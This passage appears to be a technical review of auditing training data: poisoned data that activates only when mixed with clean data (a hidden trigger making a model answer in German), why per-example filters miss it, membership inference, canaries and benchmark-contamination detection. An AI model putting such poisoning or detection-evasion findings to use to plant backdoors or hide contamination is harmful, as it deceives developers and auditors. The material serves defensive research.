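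Another method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher and works only after training on them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compares the changes in parameters. The trait should change the parameters by about the same amount every time, while the changes from useful skills vary with the task. STIFLE therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance. If a skill contributes 1, 5 and 9 in three datasets, the average is 5 and the variance is 10.7, which gives 0.5. If the trait contributes 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9, the average is 1 and the variance is 0.02, which gives 50.

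Removing the direction that STIFLE found suppressed the animal preference with little effect on the tasks. Greatly amplifying it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let an auditor identify the trait. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one model and left backdoors to future work. A backdoor might not fit their assumption that the trait appears consistently across tasks.

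### Poison that works only when mixed with clean data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported that clean data can activate poisoned data that is harmless by itself. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A new student trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

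The same pattern appeared in three experiments that did not involve subliminal learning. One used obsolete bird names, which can lead a model to write as if it were the 19th century. Another used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the test it has to pass, with an instruction that asked for reward hacking. The third trained an image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch and were wrongly labeled 7.

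| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison without added clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names for Michael | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking under a special instruction | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch | Other patched digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

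Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, so longer training does not explain the German result. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, since replacing them all with general instructions also gave 0%. With 30,000 examples in total, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and fell to 0% when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues offer a toy model as an explanation. Let u be the weight that the student puts on the task (continuing number lists) and v the weight on the trigger (the name Michael). The trait's predicted strength is u + v on a poisoned example, u on a clean example, and v on a chat prompt that mentions Michael. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, their model amounts to minimising

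n_p (1 − u − v)² + (a + q n_c) u² + c v²

The first term is small when the model fits the poisoned examples. The constants a and c penalise changes from the original model, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The task takes up far more of the prompt than a name does, so a is much smaller than c. The solution for v is

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

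When the student trains on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, with a = 50 and c = 1,500, v is only 0.03 and u is 0.96. The student has linked German to number lists, so the trait does not appear in conversation. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples penalizes weight on the task, and v rises to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and v stays at 0.03.

Scoring examples in isolation fails because a gradient computed on the original model depends only on that model and the example. Each poisoned list has the same gradient whether the student trained on it turns out harmless or has a backdoor, so a filter such as GradSentry, which scores examples separately, would give it the same score in both cases. In the toy model, the clean examples have zero gradient at the start because the original model already fits them.

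Using the mixed model after training does not solve the problem for every method. In the toy model, a clean example contains only the task and the query contains only the trigger, so the dot product of their gradients is zero. By contrast, an influence function gives the clean example positive influence on the backdoor, because the inverse Hessian accounts for the link between u and v in the poisoned data. This follows from the algebra, not from an experiment on a language model.

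A developer who tests a suspect source by training on it alone could also wrongly approve it. Training on the full mixture would produce the backdoor, but the developer would still have to guess the trigger to see it. Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, which eliminated the German answers in all nine settings they tried. They suggest removing or standardising other features that identify a source, but have not tested this.

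The toy model leaves some results unexplained. Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, which should be impossible under the formula. The language-model experiments all used small models and poison that the researchers constructed, so it is unclear how often such effects arise by accident.

### Why individual scores do not add up

Homeopathic learning is an extreme case of a general problem with adding up examples' scores, which is how most attribution methods predict the effect of removing a group of examples. Suppose a model learns a fact from two copies of a document, and it answers correctly 90% of the time with both copies, 90% with either one, and 10% with neither. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each should have a score of 0. Removing both lowers the rate by 80 points, so the two scores should add up to 80. No pair of scores can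 meet both conditions. Giving each copy a score of 40 correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but wrongly predicts that removing one would lower the rate by 40 points.

This kind of redundancy may be one reason filtering barely changed most of the everyday behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied. In homeopathic learning, neither the poisoned list nor the clean list has an effect alone, but together they have a large one.

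GRASP adds a correction for interactions between training examples. Let g be the gradient for the target task and uᵢ the parameter update from example i. The predicted benefit of a group is

Σᵢ g · uᵢ − λ ‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖²

The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second penalizes the size of the combined update, which grows when updates point the same way and shrinks when they oppose each other. This penalty comes from a bound on how much one step can improve the target loss when the loss curves.

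With λ = 1/3, the formula reproduces the duplicates example. If g is (1, 1) and each copy's update is (1, 0), one copy has a predicted benefit of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Two copies together have a predicted benefit of 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, so the benefit disappears only if both are removed. If the second example's update were (0, 1) instead, the pair's predicted benefit would be 4/3, because the updates would not overlap.

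To keep computation low, GRASP summarises each example by its final-layer activations and prediction errors. It uses separate tasks to tune the weights on the interaction terms, because the theory does not give a usable value. Min and colleagues tested GRASP by retraining a 50-million-parameter model on different subsets of its data. GRASP's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the actual results on five benchmarks, compared with 0.17 for TracIn and 0.12 for TRAK. Without the interaction terms, GRASP's correlation fell to 0.09.

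The correction mattered most when the subsets left out a lot of data. On a science benchmark, when the subsets kept only 20% of the data, the correlation was 0.52 with the interaction terms and −0.29 without them. When they kept 99%, it was 0.21 either way. An auditor who wants to remove a fifth of a dataset therefore has more reason to model interactions than one who wants to remove a few documents.

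These benchmarks measured general knowledge and reasoning, not hidden backdoors. GRASP's penalty also depends only on the training examples, not the query, but two examples can be redundant for one behaviour and complementary for another. For example, clean and poisoned number lists both teach a model to continue lists, but only their combination teaches it to answer Michael in German.

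## Membership inference from gradient norms

An auditor may only need to know whether a model trained on an example, not how the example affected the model. A novelist may suspect that a developer used a book without permission, and a hospital may worry that a model reveals whose records it was trained on. Researchers call the training examples members and all other examples non-members. Training directly reduces the loss on members, so a member should have a smaller gradient than a comparable non-member.

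In the four-point fit from the earlier sections, the gradient on the point 10 is −6 when the point is in the data. Without it, the best fit would be θ = 2 and the gradient would be −8, so membership shrinks the gradient by a quarter. With n points, membership shrinks a point's gradient by a fraction 1/n. For a million points, that is far too little to notice beside the ordinary differences between points. A model with more parameters can adapt more to each example. In linear regression with p parameters, the average shrinkage is p/n. The signal is therefore strongest when a large model trains for a long time on a small dataset.

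### What the norm adds to the loss

Computing a gradient takes more time and access than computing a loss, so the norm has to reveal something that the loss doesn't. Suppose a model gives the correct token the probability p, and let q = 1 − p be the probability it gives to all the wrong tokens together. As in the analysis of GradSentry, the output layer's gradient for one prediction is the outer product of the errors in the predicted probabilities and the internal vector h. Its norm is

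‖h‖ × √(q² + Σ pⱼ²), summed over the wrong tokens j

The sum reaches its maximum, q², when one wrong token has all of the probability q, and is close to zero when thousands of wrong tokens share q evenly. The norm therefore lies between q‖h‖ and √2 q‖h‖. The loss is −log p, so it determines q exactly.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Gradient norm, if ‖h‖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
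| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 to 1.27 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

At the output layer, the norm adds only the length of h and some information about how the model spreads probability over the wrong tokens. It also barely separates very surprising tokens from one another. The loss triples between the last two rows, but the norm hardly changes. *Gap-K%* (2026) derives its membership score from the same gradient by comparing the log-probability of the model's top prediction with that of the actual token. This requires only the output probabilities, not parameter gradients.

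The gradient norm of a whole text also depends on the text's length, as it did in the LESS experiments. If the members in a test are longer than the non-members, their gradients could be smaller for that reason alone. Any further information about membership would have to come from the deeper layers.

Theorists disagree about whether a model's parameters reveal more about membership than the loss does. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the best possible attack needs only the loss, given some assumptions about how training distributes the parameters. Suppose training ends at θ with a probability proportional to e^(−S/T), where S is the total training loss and T is a constant. Adding an example z to the data multiplies this probability by e^(−L(z; θ)/T) and by a factor that does not depend on θ. Someone who knows the loss on z would then learn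 nothing more about membership from the parameters. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reply that this result does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, and that the best attack does need the parameters. Their own attack uses the inverse Hessian, as influence functions do. Their argument supports using the parameters, but it does not show that the gradient norm is the right measure of membership.

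### An early attack on small classifiers

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, used this reasoning to build an early attack. They trained a neural network to recognise members from the target model's gradients, activations, predictions and loss. They assumed the attacker knew half of the training set and could use it to train the attack. The table compares this attack with one that used only the model's predictions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

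| Target model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack from predictions | Attack from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | 99% | 44% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, images | 89% | 73% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, images | 100% | 82% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital records | 81.6% | 52% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records | 100% | 80% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Gradients improved the attack every time, by between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points. The attack used whole gradients, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the norm, but other results suggest that the norm mattered. In the model trained on shopping records, last-layer gradients shrank during training for members but not for non-members. The attack also worked better on DenseNet than on ResNet, and the norms of members and non-members overlapped less in DenseNet. On AlexNet, the last layer's gradient alone gave almost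 the same accuracy as the gradients of the last four layers together. This fits the derivation above, since the last layer's gradient is closely tied to the loss and AlexNet gained the least from gradients.

These were favourable conditions. The models of hospital and shopping records made 100 passes through 10,000 and 20,000 records.

### When a model sees most text once

Developers often train large language models for about one pass over most of their pretraining text. A single step on a paragraph changes the parameters slightly, and millions of later steps on other text partly overwrite the change. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that redundancy in the data further weakens the membership signal. Web text contains so many near-copies that a document outside the training set may share most of its sentences with one inside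 it, and the model would then have a small gradient on both. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often misclassify such near-copies as members. They conclude that an attack can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but not which of them were in its training set.

The best estimate of how much signal remains comes from an experiment that used losses instead of gradients. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the LiRA attack on models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of the reference models have therefore trained on any given text, and the rest have not, which gives two distributions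 of losses for that text. LiRA then checks which distribution better fits the attacked model's loss on the text. Because LiRA compares this loss only with other losses on the same text, being easy to predict does not by itself make a text look like a member.

Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack and trained over 4,000 models in total. After one pass over the recommended amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. The model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC and the model with a billion parameters had an AUC of 0.553, so the AUC did not rise steadily with model size.

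Repeating the training data made members easier to identify. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts that came late in training also tended to be easier to identify, as expected if later steps overwrite earlier ones.

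Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 were not. An outside auditor would usually do worse, because they could not train 128 copies of a large model. The experiment sets a benchmark for attacks that use losses, but the argument of Suri and colleagues implies that attacks that use gradients might do better. Still, a reported AUC far above 0.7 on text that a model was trained on once needs unusually good evidence.

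### G-Drift and its test data

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, report much higher figures for a method that uses gradients. G-Drift takes a question and its answer and records the model's loss on the answer's first token, the raw score it gives that token, and the projection of its last hidden state onto a fixed random direction. It then takes one step in the direction that raises the loss:

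θ′ = θ + η g(z), with η = 0.01

It records the same quantities again, along with how far the hidden state has moved. A logistic regression learns to separate members from non-members using these seven numbers. On questions based on WikiMIA, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, the AUC was 0.960 for Llama-3.2 1B, 0.999 for Gemma-3 4B and almost 1 for GPT-Neo 2.7B.

To first order, the step raises the loss by η‖g(z)‖², so the change in loss should reflect the gradient norm. But this change hardly differed between members and non-members. In Llama, after Ranjan and colleagues rescaled the changes to run from 0 to 1, the average was 0.302 for members and 0.300 for non-members. If the step was small enough for the approximation to hold, the gradient norm did not separate the two groups. The measurements taken after the step also added little, since the AUC for Llama was still 0.950 without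 them.

Ranjan and colleagues describe the step in G-Drift as a test of how strongly the model resists forgetting an example, but no training follows the step, so nothing can counteract it. Nasr and colleagues tested a version with further training. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The central server can raise the loss on a suspected record and send the altered model back to a participant. If the participant holds that record, its next round of training sharply reduces the gradient again. On DenseNet, this raised the server's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.1%.

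G-Drift's results may have a simpler explanation in the choice of examples. The non-members were either facts from after the model's pretraining or questions paired with plausible wrong answers, though an appendix describes them as similar questions with other content and excerpts from books. Under the main description, members are true and mostly older facts, while non-members are recent or false. A model that had never trained on either group would probably still assign "Paris" a higher probability than a wrong city as the capital of France. The classifier could therefore reach a high AUC by separating true answers from false ones. Ranjan and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the members, so the tests do not cover text that appeared once in pretraining.

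Ranjan and colleagues report no control for this. One control would be to run the same classifier on the model before fine-tuning, when the two groups do not yet differ in membership. Another would be to fine-tune a second model on the non-members instead and check whether the predictions reverse.

### Classifiers that never query the model

The same kind of flaw affects much of the research on membership inference. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested simple classifiers that tried to separate members from non-members without using the model. Such a classifier could do no better than chance if the two groups differed only in membership, but it beat the best published attack on all eight datasets tested.

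WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. A rule that looked only for dates in the text caught 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. A classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Choosing texts from shortly before and after a cutoff date reduced the differences between members and non-members but did not remove them. Das and colleagues compared research papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month.

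*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GDS, which attaches untrained LoRA matrices to a model and computes their gradients on each candidate text. It summarises each gradient matrix with eight numbers, such as the average size of its entries and the share of the total that comes from the largest tenth. A small neural network then learns from labelled examples to recognise members. With LLaMA-7B, GDS had an AUC of 0.96 on WikiMIA. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 84% of members, fewer than the word-count classifier caught without using the model.

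The GDS paper checked for this problem by deleting all the years from the texts. The AUC fell to 0.84, although other clues to a text's age would have remained. A classifier trained on research papers had an AUC of only 0.66 on WikiMIA, so much of what it had learned was specific to one dataset. The paper also tested GDS on MIMIR, a harder benchmark whose members and non-members are more alike. For Pythia-6.9B, GDS had an AUC of 0.65 on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts and 0.57 on its general web pages. Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens and needs no gradients or labelled examples, had 0.68 and 0.56. In a timing test on one text, GDS took 1,001 milliseconds and a simple loss calculation took 70.

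An auditor can also test for membership without the loss. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give a model the beginning of a text, sample several continuations, and measure how much they overlap with the real ending. They report results comparable to or better than those of attacks that use losses or token probabilities. However, some of their tests use WikiMIA, and they acknowledge that the difference in dates between its member and non-member texts may distort those results.

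### Why a high score is not proof

Better benchmarks would show which attacks work on average, but an author who accuses a developer has to show that the test would rarely produce a false accusation. The relevant false-positive rate is the probability that a model trained without the author's text, but otherwise in the same way, would score as high as the accused model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the developer can establish this rate. Doing so would require training new models without the text, and an outsider has neither the rest of the training data nor the exact procedure. For a large model, the training would also be prohibitively expensive.

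Scores on other texts can't be used to estimate how often a test would wrongly flag a particular text. Suppose a model trained without a certain article is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1 on it, but always has a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. A rule that accuses the developer of training on a text whenever the loss is below 0.5 would make no errors on the other texts, but it would be wrong about this article half the time.

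Unpublished drafts, which the model cannot have trained on, are still a flawed comparison because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites. This objection applies to gradients as much as to losses, since seeing the name in those other texts during training would make both smaller.

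The problem disappears if the author plants something random before publication. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of an article's web page. Once the model is released, an auditor computes its loss on the real number and on 999 other random numbers, then ranks them. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. At most ten of them can have the ten lowest losses, so the chance of a false accusation at that cut-off is at most 1%. In general, with N possible numbers and a cut-off at rank k,

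false-positive rate ≤ k/N

The proof requires that the number be chosen at random and have no influence on other text in the training data. It holds for any score, so an auditor could rank the numbers by gradient norm instead. That might change how often the test detects real training, but it would not change the limit on false accusations.

Such a planted example is called a canary. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other designs. A publisher can watermark its text by using a secret random key to favour certain words, then test whether the model's output favours the same words. An accuser can also get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A novelist whose book is already in print can use only this last method, and it will often fail even when the model was trained on the book. Hayes and colleagues examined the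 713 members among LiRA's 1,000 most confident answers and found that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing even the easiest one.

### Gradient canaries

A developer that audits its own training knows exactly which examples it used, so it can measure how much an attacker could learn. The usual purpose is to check a claim of differential privacy. This is a guarantee that adding or removing one example makes any outcome of training at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. It limits every membership test, whether the test uses losses, gradients or anything else:

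true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most about 2.7% of members.

The standard way to guarantee differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Hong and colleagues tested as a defence against poisoning. It limits each example's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the gradients, and adds noise with standard deviation σC to each entry of the sum. A programming error or a wrong calculation of the privacy parameter ε could leave the model less private than the developer believes.

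A gradient canary tests for such errors. The auditor picks a random direction u and tosses a coin. On heads, the auditor adds a vector of length C in the direction u to the sum of gradients, as if a training example had produced it, though no such example has to exist. The auditor then takes the dot product of the noisy sum with u. On average this is C if the canary is present and about 0 if it is absent, with a standard deviation of σC. The real examples hardly interfere, because almost every direction in a large model is nearly at right angles to u. With a billion parameters, a summed gradient of length 1,000C would typically contribute only about 0.03C.

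If the canary enters each of T steps, the auditor can add up the T dot products. The difference between presence and absence grows to TC, while the noise grows only to √T σC, so the two cases are √T/σ standard deviations apart. With σ = 10 and T = 100, they are one standard deviation apart. As in the f-INE example with μ = 1, a test with a false-positive rate of 5% would then detect about 26% of canaries. Rearranging the inequality and ignoring δ gives

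ε ≥ log(0.26/0.05) ≈ 1.65

If the developer had claimed ε = 1, the test should have detected no more than 13.6%, so the claim would be false.

In practice, the auditor creates many canaries in different directions and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. Since only the coin toss separates the canaries left out from those that went in, the ones left out form a comparison group, which an outside accuser lacks. The auditor can then measure both error rates directly, with a statistical uncertainty that depends on the number of canaries.

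The test measures what someone who saw every training step could learn about an example with the most conspicuous gradient possible. Someone with only the finished model would learn much less about an ordinary paragraph. The result is also only a lower bound on ε, so an audit that detects few canaries does not prove that the guarantee holds.

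## Detecting benchmark contamination

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and contamination can inflate these scores. An auditor needs to know whether the training corpus contains a test question or a paraphrase of it, and whether training on it raised the score. Finding the question does not show that it raised the score, because the model might have been able to solve it anyway.

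*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect directly with 2,048 programming tasks. Each task offered four values to insert into a piece of code, and only a private table identified the correct one, so programming skill could not help a model choose. Singh trained one LoRA on the answers to half of the tasks and another on the answers to the other half. Each task could then be scored with one model that was trained on its answer and one that was not.

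Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the chance level. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks had a different structure but the same answer. Singh ran the LoRAs at less than half strength, which may be why these gains look small for answers that each appeared 64 times in training. So the experiment shows that exposure can raise a score even after rewording, but it doesn't measure how much a real leak would add.

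### Searching the corpus for test questions

An auditor who has the training corpus can search it for the exact wording of benchmark questions. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed index that stores 46 terabytes of web text in 20 terabytes and can count a phrase's occurrences in seconds. TrackStar's gradient index for C4, by contrast, was far larger than the text itself.

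To check a question, they take a 50-character string starting at each word and calculate

η = strings that occur in the corpus / strings checked

They call a question dirty if η is at least 80%, suspicious if it is between 20% and 80%, and clean if it is below 20%. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in three collections of text.

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
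|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The SQuAD figures are the hardest to interpret because, for reading comprehension, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages rather than the questions, and a model may have seen a passage without seeing the test questions. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. In the 2025 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. Only 1% to 3% of the dirty entries were false alarms, mostly very short questions that matched unrelated text.

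Exact matching is easy to defeat. Suppose a question has 30 words of five letters each, which gives 22 nine-word strings to check. Replacing the ninth word breaks nine of them, and replacing the eighteenth breaks nine more. The remaining four give an η of 18%, so a copy with two changed words counts as clean.

*BenchMarker* (2026) instead searches the web for close matches and has a language model judge them. This identified which questions were online more accurately than exact matching with an earlier version of Infini-gram. But a question can be online without being in a particular model's training data.

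### What attribution could add

Training data attribution, with the loss on the correct answer as the query, could in principle help auditors find paraphrased benchmark questions and estimate how much training examples affected that loss. A paraphrase or a worked solution could rank highly without sharing any long string with the question. An unrelated question in the same format could also rank highly, so the auditor would still have to read the top results.

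An influence score estimates how much a training example changed the loss, but a benchmark usually counts only right and wrong answers. If removing a leaked question lowered the probability of the correct option from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss would rise but the model would still choose that option. If the training data contained several copies of the question, the auditor would also have to add up their influence, and such sums can be wrong when the model learns the same thing from each copy.

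In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few direct tests of attribution on leaked benchmark questions. Their method, also called STRIDE, uses small trained modules rather than per-example gradients. Each module adjusts the model's activations to imitate the effect of training on one random subset of the data. STRIDE applies every module to the query, then looks for a small set of training examples that would explain the changes in loss. For example, if the loss falls for exactly the subsets that contain a certain document, STRIDE attributes the fall to that document. The gradient method in the test was LoGra.

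Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text that included 22 to 68 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with 100 copies of each problem. The models solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems and 10% to 12% of the others. For each leaked problem, the researchers checked whether its training copy was among the 100 examples that each method scored highest or the 100 it scored lowest. LoGra placed the copy in either group for 62.1% of the problems, compared with about 1.1% by chance. STRIDE did so for 32.6%, and at least one of the two methods did for 74.2%.

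These results are hard to interpret as estimates of an effect because they count both ends of the ranking. In one model with 45 leaked problems, LoGra put 15 copies near the top, 12 near the bottom with large negative scores, and 18 in between with scores near zero. The negative scores imply that training on a problem made its solution less likely, which is implausible because the model had learned to solve most of the leaked problems. STRIDE's scores are never negative, so its lowest 100 examples had an estimated influence of zero.

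An auditor could not have used the scores to identify the leaked problems, either. In the same model, a leaked problem's highest LoGra score averaged about 390,000, compared with 1.9 million for a problem that had not leaked. This may be because the model had learned the leaked problems so well that their gradients had become small.

AirRep, a text encoder, found 91.9% of the copies and usually ranked them first. It did about equally well whether or not the model had memorised the problem, so it was detecting matching text rather than an effect on the model. Dagli and colleagues do not give this breakdown for LoGra or STRIDE. All the leaks were exact copies, which a string search would also find, so the experiment does not test whether gradients can find paraphrases.

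Other direct tests of gradient-based detection on leaked benchmarks appear to be rare. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing their gradient detector, GDS, on benchmark questions. LeakScale's design would allow a better test because it measures the effect of exposure on each task. Researchers could check whether influence scores predict which tasks gained the most from exposure.

### How reinforcement learning hides contamination

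An auditor without access to the training data has to look for signs of contamination in the model. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) adds example questions to the prompt and measures how the model's confidence changes. The examples usually raise confidence on an unfamiliar dataset but may lower it on one the model has memorised. Many other detectors check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the suspect text.

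In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models that write out long solutions before answering. They leaked half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks and checked whether each detector could separate the leaked questions from the other half. Most of the detectors scored solutions written by the model under test, because an outside auditor would not have the solutions used in training.

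In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean reasoning examples plus three copies of each leaked question with a solution. The model averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on the clean examples alone. They then trained it on other problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces the better ones.

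The table gives the AUC for six of the detectors. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on leaked questions as the final step.

| Detector | After the leak | After GRPO on clean problems | Leak as the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Loss | 0.755 | 0.613 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Min-K%, least likely tokens | 0.750 | 0.613 | 0.55–0.62 |
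| Max-K%, most likely tokens | 0.698 | 0.524 | 0.51–0.59 |
| CDD, similarity of repeated answers | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Verbatim, completing the question | 0.528 | 0.522 | 0.50–0.57 |

This version of LiRA uses a single reference model, not the 128 that Hayes and colleagues trained. It was the best detector before GRPO and remained useful afterwards, although its AUC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.873 to 0.636. After 156 steps of GRPO on Qwen, the loss, Min-K% and Max-K% detectors performed close to chance.

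After GRPO, the model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model given clean data at both stages, so it had not simply forgotten the leaked questions. Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the leak. Wang and colleagues attribute GRPO's effect on detection to clipping, a part of the algorithm that discards updates once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the attempt. The AUC of the loss detector fell from 0.755 to 0.613 with clipping and was 0.733 without it. A related algorithm gave a similar result.

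The proposed theoretical explanation is that clipping reduces the influence of unusual solutions, which are more common for unseen questions, and this lets the loss on those questions fall faster. The derivation assumes that reinforcement learning uses both halves of the benchmark, but the leak also became harder to detect after training on other problems, which the derivation doesn't cover. The experiments with clipping switched off are therefore better evidence than the theory.

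When the leak came last in training, one model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but the detectors found little. The model's confidence had risen by similar amounts on leaked and unseen questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that it learned ways of reasoning that carry over to similar questions. If so, comparing leaked questions with unseen ones would miss part of the effect.

None of the ten detectors used gradients. The results still give some reason to doubt that gradient norms would detect contamination, because the norm at the output layer depends closely on the token probabilities. If those probabilities become similar for leaked and unseen questions, the norms probably will too. Deeper layers or gradient directions might retain a difference, but this experiment does not show whether they do. A detector that found one would still need a known false-positive rate before its result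 could count as proof. *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* (2026) similarly warns that its own detector's outputs are only probabilistic.

Reinforcement learning does not change the training corpus, so an auditor who has the corpus can still search it. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release more intermediate checkpoints. In their main experiment, a checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning step (GRPO) would have made the contamination much easier to detect.

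### Benchmarks with a planted signal

Benchmark creators can avoid the false-positive problem by planting a random signal before release. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rephrases each question. At every token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model favours tokens from that list. In one example, 73% of the tokens in the rephrased question were green.

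The auditor feeds the suspect model the published questions and records its most likely next token at each position. If the model never trained on the questions, its predictions don't depend on the key, so each has a 50% chance of being green. If S of N predictions are green, the p-value is the probability of getting at least S heads in N tosses of a fair coin. The auditor counts each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once, so that repeated phrases don't distort the result.

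A small bias is enough to detect contamination if the benchmark is large. In one test, 53% of 47,000 predictions were green, which is 13 standard deviations above one half and gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹. With 1,000 predictions, the same 53% would give a p-value of about 0.03.

Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models for 10,000 steps and replaced up to 16 of the ordinary batches with watermarked benchmark questions. They measured accuracy with a different prompt from the one used in training. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, and the p-value for each benchmark.

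| Contaminated steps | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (p = 0.5) | 0 (p = 0.5) | 0 (p = 0.13) |
| 4 | +4.3 (p = 0.001) | +3.1 (p = 0.06) | +5.1 (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶) |
| 8 | +9.5 (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶) | +9.9 (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵) | +10.2 (p < 10⁻¹²) |
| 16 | +18.2 (p < 10⁻¹²) | +24.9 (p < 10⁻¹²) | +23.5 (p < 10⁻¹²) |

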